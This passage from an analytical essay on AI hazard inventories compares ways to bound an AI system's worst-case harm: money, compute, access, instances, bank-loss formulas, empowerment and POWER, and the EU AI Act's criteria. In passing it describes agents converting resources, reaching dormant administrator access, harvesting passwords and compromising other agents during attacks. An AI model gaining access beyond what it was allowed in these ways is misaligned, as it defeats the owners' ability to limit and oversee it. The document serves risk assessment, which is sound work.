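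New information can also reduce the computing power and expertise a recipient needs. At a billion steps a second, the 2^64 steps once needed to break the smallest version of HAWK would take 585 years, while the 2^38 steps of the new attack would take less than five minutes. An inventory of machines able to break it would therefore have grown from only large computing centres to include nearly every laptop. Recipients would also need little expertise, because Anthropic's paper includes working demonstration code.

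For some harms, the recipient needs nothing beyond the information. Someone who follows bad advice to stop taking a medicine risks only their own health, but a popular assistant could give that advice to millions of people. Infectious diseases are even harder to measure, because they can spread after the material in a laboratory has been counted.

The limit weakens further as a system reaches more people, because their combined resources come closer to including everything in the world. A system that talks to a dozen people can draw only on what those people have, whereas 1.2 billion users will include chemists, electricians and power station staff.

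The materials recipients have set a useful limit only when the harm requires something scarce that better instructions can't replace, such as plutonium. In that case, controlling the material works whether the instructions come from an AI system, a library or an engineer.

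## Combining the measures

A prepaid balance limits one kind of loss, and the other candidates each fail at least one of the four tests. But several numbers can together set a limit that none of them sets alone. For example, multiplying a tank's height, width and length gives a limit on how much chlorine it can hold. A similar calculation might give a limit for an AI system, and the simplest options are to add the candidates, multiply them or take the smallest.

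### Adding them up

Adding the measures together only makes sense if they share a unit. Suppose one AI system controls $1,000 and a robot with 18,000 joules of kinetic energy, and another controls $10,000 and a robot with 1,000 joules. Adding the numbers gives 19,000 for the first system and 11,000 for the second. If the energy is measured in kilojoules instead, the totals become 1,018 and 10,001, and the second system looks far more dangerous, although neither system has changed.

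Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, keep a separate total for each kind of harm rather than converting everything into money to get a common unit. They see no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a dollar and a breach of the rules, and write that choosing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Both researchers work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

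Adding the limits on one kind of harm can give the maximum possible harm of that kind. If the warehouse system has a prepaid balance of $320,000 for fertiliser and another of $50,000 for spare parts, the company's direct loss through the two accounts is at most $370,000. The total is reliable if the list includes every account, each account has its own limit and using one can't raise the limit on another.

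The last condition often fails when the routes to harm differ. The store holds 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, and the larger balance would buy another 800 at $400 a tonne. A limit on explosions therefore has to assume 1,600 tonnes if the store has room for that much.

### Multiplying them

Changing the units doesn't affect a ranking by product. Switching from joules to kilojoules divides every system's product by 1,000, so the first of the two systems above stays ahead.

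Multiplying the measures together gives zero if any one of them is zero. The fertiliser assistant controls no money, so its product is zero, although its advice could affect 60,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. The product can also rise when the danger doesn't. Doubling the warehouse system's instances from 50 to 100 would double its product, even though the store could still explode only once.

Multiplication works better if one factor limits the harm from each event and the others count how many times it could happen. In the tax-advice example, 1,000 instances gave 80,000 answers before the company stopped them. If each answer could move at most $50 of a customer's money, the total loss would be at most $4 million. The product limits the total loss, which no single factor does alone. The $4 million limit holds only if the $50 limit per answer is firm and the company can reliably stop the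 instances within eight hours.

### The smallest factor

Suppose an army has 200 drones and 150 warheads, and each attack uses up one of each. It can make at most 150 attacks, however many spare drones it has. The general rule is:

greatest harm = smallest of (amount held ÷ amount needed per unit of harm)

The result is an upper limit only if the harm requires every quantity and nobody can exchange one for another. If an attack could use a home-made bomb instead of a warhead, or the army could trade spare drones for warheads, 150 would no longer be the limit.

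Most of the candidates for AI fail the first condition, because a system can do great harm with none of them.

| Quantity set to zero | Harm that is still possible |
|---|---|
| Money | One instance switches off the ventilation in the ammonium nitrate store |
| Connected machines | A trading program loses $460 million, as Knight Capital's did |
| Access privileges | The fertiliser assistant gives dangerous advice about storage |

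An AI system needs at least one running instance to start causing harm, but one can be enough. It also needs a model, which takes some compute to train, but nobody knows the minimum compute needed for a model that could do serious damage. Some harmful actions, such as switching off a fan, take very little skill.

The rule is more useful for one particular accident. Suppose the warehouse system needs money, permission to order and floor space to add to its stock of ammonium nitrate. Its balance would pay for 800 tonnes, its permission covers 500 and the floor has room for 300, so it can add at most 300 tonnes.

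That limit also depends on the second condition. If the system could rent another large store for $20,000, it would still have enough money for 750 tonnes. Floor space would no longer be the constraint, so the limit would rise to the 500 tonnes that its permission allows.

### What a million dollars can become

Money is the easiest of the candidate measures to convert into the others. If renting one AI chip costs $3 an hour, a million dollars pays for about 333,000 chip-hours, or roughly 460 chips for a month.

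If the chips are H100s, 28 groups of sixteen could run 392 instances of the warehouse system's model, at 14 instances per group. If an inventory listed the million dollars but no chips, taking the smaller of the number of instances the money could pay for and the number the chips could run would give zero.

If used for training instead, the same chip-hours would provide 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, a hundredth of the compute used to train the warehouse system's model. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to a model's training compute, so the money could pay for fine-tuning that changes what the model can do. The same money could instead buy 2,500 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, about three times what is in the store.

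A system can convert compute and access into money or further access. Someone who controls 460 chips can rent them out for a million dollars a month. An agent with access to email might find a password reset link for a bank account, and one with more instances can try more passwords. A limit on one quantity is therefore only as strong as the limits on everything a system could convert into it.

If the prices are known, exchange doesn't rule out a ceiling. Any combination of chips and fertiliser that the system can buy has to satisfy:

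3 × chip-hours + 400 × tonnes ≤ 1,000,000

An analyst could calculate the harm from every affordable combination and take the largest. But prices change, and if chip rental fell to $1.50 an hour, the same budget would rent about 920 chips for a month. Access is harder to include because it often has no price. For example, a password left in a shared file costs nothing but could be worth more than the whole budget.

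### A formula from bank lending

Nagaraj and Lee's main proposal is a product, which they adapted from the way banks estimate losses on loans:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost × amount owed at default

For a $100,000 loan with a 2 per cent chance of default, where the bank would recover 60 per cent of the debt, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × 100,000, or $800. The version for an AI agent is:

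expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability grows with the number of steps the agent takes between human checks:

probability of a harmful action = 1 − (1 − chance per step)^steps

An agent with a 0.4 per cent chance of harm at each step has a 4.7 per cent chance of doing something harmful over 12 steps and a 9.2 per cent chance over 24. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although they write that the probability more than doubles when the chance per step is small.

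Severity is the size of the harm, reduced by the share that people can reverse. That share is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then correcting it. If staff notice 90 per cent of mistakes in time and can correct 80 per cent of those, they reverse 72 per cent of the harm and 28 per cent remains.

The blast radius includes most of what the earlier candidates measure, such as the accounts, systems and money within the agent's reach. The number of steps between checks is a useful addition because an owner can count the steps and reduce them by checking the agent's work more often.

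The result is an average, but a hazard inventory has to limit the worst case. The $100,000 loan has an expected loss of $800, but the bank could lose all $100,000. To get an upper bound from the agent's formula, an analyst would have to set the probability to 1 and assume that none of the harm is reversed. The result then depends only on the size of the harm and the blast radius, so both need limits.

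### Dormant access

When banks estimate how much a customer would owe at default, they count part of the customer's unused credit, because people in financial trouble tend to borrow more. The fraction they count is called a credit conversion factor. For example, a customer who owes $2,000 on a credit card with a $10,000 limit has $8,000 of unused credit. If the bank counts half of that, it treats the debt as $6,000.

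Nagaraj and Lee apply the same idea to access that an agent has but doesn't normally use, and to routes by which it could gain more:

blast radius = access in use + conversion factor × dormant access

For example, suppose an agent has permission to read 10,000 customer records and could reach another 990,000 through an old administrator account.

| Conversion factor | Records counted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
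| 0.2 | 208,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

A factor of 0 gives the same result as an ordinary list of permissions. A factor of 0.2 might be a good estimate of the average if agents in this position typically reach a fifth of the extra records. But it isn't an upper bound, because the agent can read everything if the old account works.

Only a factor of 1 gives an upper limit, and using it is like treating a half-full tank as full. Nagaraj and Lee also expect the factor to be highest during an attack, so a value based on ordinary days would be too low then. Even a factor of 1 covers only the dormant access that someone has found and listed.

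### Factors that rise together

Multiplying three averages gives the right expected harm only if the factors are independent. In an attack they may all get worse at once.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions with a customer service agent, each with 12 steps at which it could do harm. In 3 per cent of the sessions, an attack raised the chance of a financially harmful action from 0.4 to 18 per cent per step. It also cut the share of harm that staff could reverse from 85 to 25 per cent and made the blast radius two and a half times as large. Over 12 steps, the higher rate works out to a 91 per cent chance of at least one harmful action, up from 4.7 per cent.

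The expected loss was $1,775 per session because the factors rose together. If they had been independent, it would have been $838. Losses exceeded about $17,000 in one session in a hundred and about $373,000 in one in a thousand. Attacks caused nearly all of the largest 1 per cent of losses.

Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters to illustrate the effect and didn't estimate them from real agents, so the dollar figures aren't forecasts. Whatever the exact values, multiplying the factors' averages gives too low an answer if the factors tend to rise together.

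A similar problem affects groups of agents. The simulation also estimated how much money would cover the recoverable financial losses in 99 cases out of 100.

| Agents | Cover needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 agents with independent failures | $153 |
| 256 agents on one shared model | $782 |

Independent agents need less cover each because they usually don't have high losses on the same day. Agents that share a model tend to, so the whole group needs about $200,000 of cover, compared with $39,000 if the failures are independent.

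In Nagaraj and Lee's figures, each agent in a group of 256 on a shared model needs only about a third of the cover that a lone agent needs. That is a larger benefit than they describe, since they say such agents gain essentially nothing from being in a group. But adding more agents can't remove the part of the risk that they share.

Using several different models would reduce that part but not always eliminate it. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents on different models can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress. A compromised agent can also compromise others. If each compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, an incident that starts with one agent will reach about two in total. At 0.9 it will reach about ten, and above 1 it can spread through much of the group. The number of instances alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it has to be combined with a map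 of which agents can influence which.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Banks hold capital, a reserve of money, to absorb losses larger than the average. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because a reserve can replace lost money but can't retrieve a leaked database.

Suppose an agent mistakenly makes an irreversible payment of at least $50,000 in 0.59 per cent of sessions. These mistakes then account for 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, so the average loss in that worst 1 per cent is at least $29,500. If the company can tolerate an average of only $2,500, getting better at reversing other mistakes won't be enough. It has to prevent the agent from making these payments, for example with a spending limit that separate software enforces.

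The proof assumes that human review can't stop an irreversible payment. Nagaraj and Lee accept that review can partly replace prevention if it stops some of these payments. In their main simulation, review could stop some of them, and about 660 catastrophic actions still got through per million sessions.

Monitoring and repair can make the average accident less severe, but removing the dangerous action makes the worst possible accident less severe. This conclusion is close to Kletz's advice to chemical companies.

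### Counting the states a system can reach

Another approach is to skip the five quantities and consider every situation, called a state, that a system could bring about. For a system that controls four two-position switches, a state could be the positions of all four, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states.

The measure closest to a hazard inventory is the worst reachable harm:

worst reachable harm = the greatest harm in any state that the system can bring about

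Two better-known measures count a system's options without considering how harmful they are. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced "empowerment" in 2005. It measures how much influence an agent's actions have over what it later observes. If every action has a certain result, the formula is:

empowerment in bits = log₂(number of different states the agent can bring about)

A broken switch adds nothing to the total, because using it doesn't change anything.

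Turner and colleagues defined the other measure, POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do if it pursued each goal perfectly. They used it to study why agents with very different goals might all benefit from keeping their options open. In a simple case, an agent picks one state and stays in it, and each goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1. The best available score then averages:

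POWER = number of states ÷ (number of states + 1)

Suppose one system at the warehouse company controls the lights in four offices. Another controls the lights in three offices and the ventilation in the ammonium nitrate store. Both can reach 16 states, so both have 4 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.94. But only the second can switch off the ventilation, which is off in eight of its 16 states.

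| What the system controls | States | Empowerment | POWER | Can it cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four office lights | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | No |
| Three office lights and the ventilation | 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | Yes |
| The ventilation only | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | Yes |
| Ten office lights | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.999 | No |

The ten office lights score highest on both measures but are among the least dangerous things in the building. Including goals that involve explosions wouldn't fix POWER, because it is an average over goals, and one such goal among a thousand would hardly change it.

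Empowerment could still be useful as an alarm. If a system's empowerment rose from 4 bits to 7 overnight, it would have gained the equivalent of three on/off switches, and someone should find out what it can now control that it couldn't before.

Worst reachable harm separates dangerous systems from harmless ones, and it is by definition an upper bound on the harm a system can cause. It also combines most of the candidates without adding or multiplying them. Access, machines and money determine which states a system can reach, and the number of instances determines how much it can do at once. Training compute has no effect on the measure, because the worst reachable state counts whether or not the system has the skill to find it.

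It is hard to calculate. Fifty on-off controls have about 10^15 combinations, and checking a million a second would take 36 years. An engineer can avoid most of that work by noticing that the lights don't affect the fertiliser. But Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure works for every system of permissions. A map of states can also omit something important, as a map of OpenAI's own computers would have omitted Hugging Face.

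Someone also has to decide how much harm each state involves, which is the same task as estimating the maximum damage for each target. Williams and Yampolskiy found that hard to do in advance. If the map includes the internet and everyone the system could persuade, the worst reachable state may be the same for almost every system.

### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act combines several measures without using a formula. Besides the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, there is a second route to the systemic-risk class. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission can designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the wording of the technical criteria at the start of the list. The whole list can be compared with the candidates:

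| Criterion in Annex XIII | Closest measure |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Training compute |
| Quality or size of the training data | Training compute |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Training compute |
| Types of input and output, such as text | None |
| Tests of capability, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability tests, instances and access privileges |
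| Effect on the EU market through the model's reach | Number of business users |
| Number of registered end-users | Number of users |

The first three criteria overlap heavily, since training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A regulator that scored each criterion and added the scores would count much the same thing three times.

According to the AI Act Service Desk, Recital 111 in the Act's introductory text calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The Act doesn't require a total, so the Commission can respond to one alarming test result even if everything else about a model looks ordinary. But two officials could reach different conclusions from the same facts, which is much less likely when they are measuring a tonnage.

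The list contains only one numerical threshold. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rule that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A European version of the warehouse company would count as one of the 10,000 whether it stored 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate or none. The list doesn't include money or connected machines, except to the extent that "tools" covers them.

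Röttger and colleagues argue that the number of users matters mainly because a slight bias can gradually change what millions of people believe. They think these harms are almost certainly happening already, but don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. That is reasonable for gradual bias, but their study deliberately leaves out where people use a model. In places such as hospitals or power stations, a popular model could do harm much more suddenly.

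### Keeping the highest score

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more structured method, based on one that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and its affordances, such as access to tools, together, and then trace how these could lead to harm.

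The list of things to check in PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* covers most of the candidate measures, including access control, access to resources, speed and scale, and the ability to operate physical equipment.

Assessors first consider one property at a time. They imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and look for new kinds of harm. For the warehouse system, they might keep the model and its skills the same but imagine it with every permission on the company's network.

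Assessors can then look at properties in combination. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example in which a system with strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computers could plan attacks that it couldn't manage if it lacked any of the three. Adding up separate scores would miss this. But the number of combinations grows quickly. The five candidates alone make ten pairs and ten groups of three, and the framework has many more properties. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend examining larger combinations through known or imagined threats, without trying to cover them all.

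Each scenario gets one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. Most likelihood levels span a factor of ten, because nobody has enough data for precise probabilities. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The report on the system then gives the highest risk level in each category, not the average. If a system has nine scenarios at level 1 and one at level 9, the average of 1.8 makes it look safe, but the highest level is 9. Reporting the highest level avoids the problem with adding up permission scores. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework also uses the highest well-justified estimate.

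The highest risk level depends on likelihood as well as severity, so it doesn't set an upper limit on severity. A catastrophe that seems very unlikely can get a lower level than a smaller accident that seems probable. The framework also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood. An analyst who wanted something closer to a hazard inventory could take the highest severity in that table and ignore the likelihoods.

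That figure would still cover only the scenarios someone had thought of, a weakness it shares with Williams and Yampolskiy's estimate for the robot vacuum cleaner. Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce omissions by working through every category and reasoning both forwards from the system and backwards from each kind of harm. They also warn that reducing the results to a single number loses important information about how the risks differ, and recommend reading the scores alongside the full record of scenarios and assumptions.
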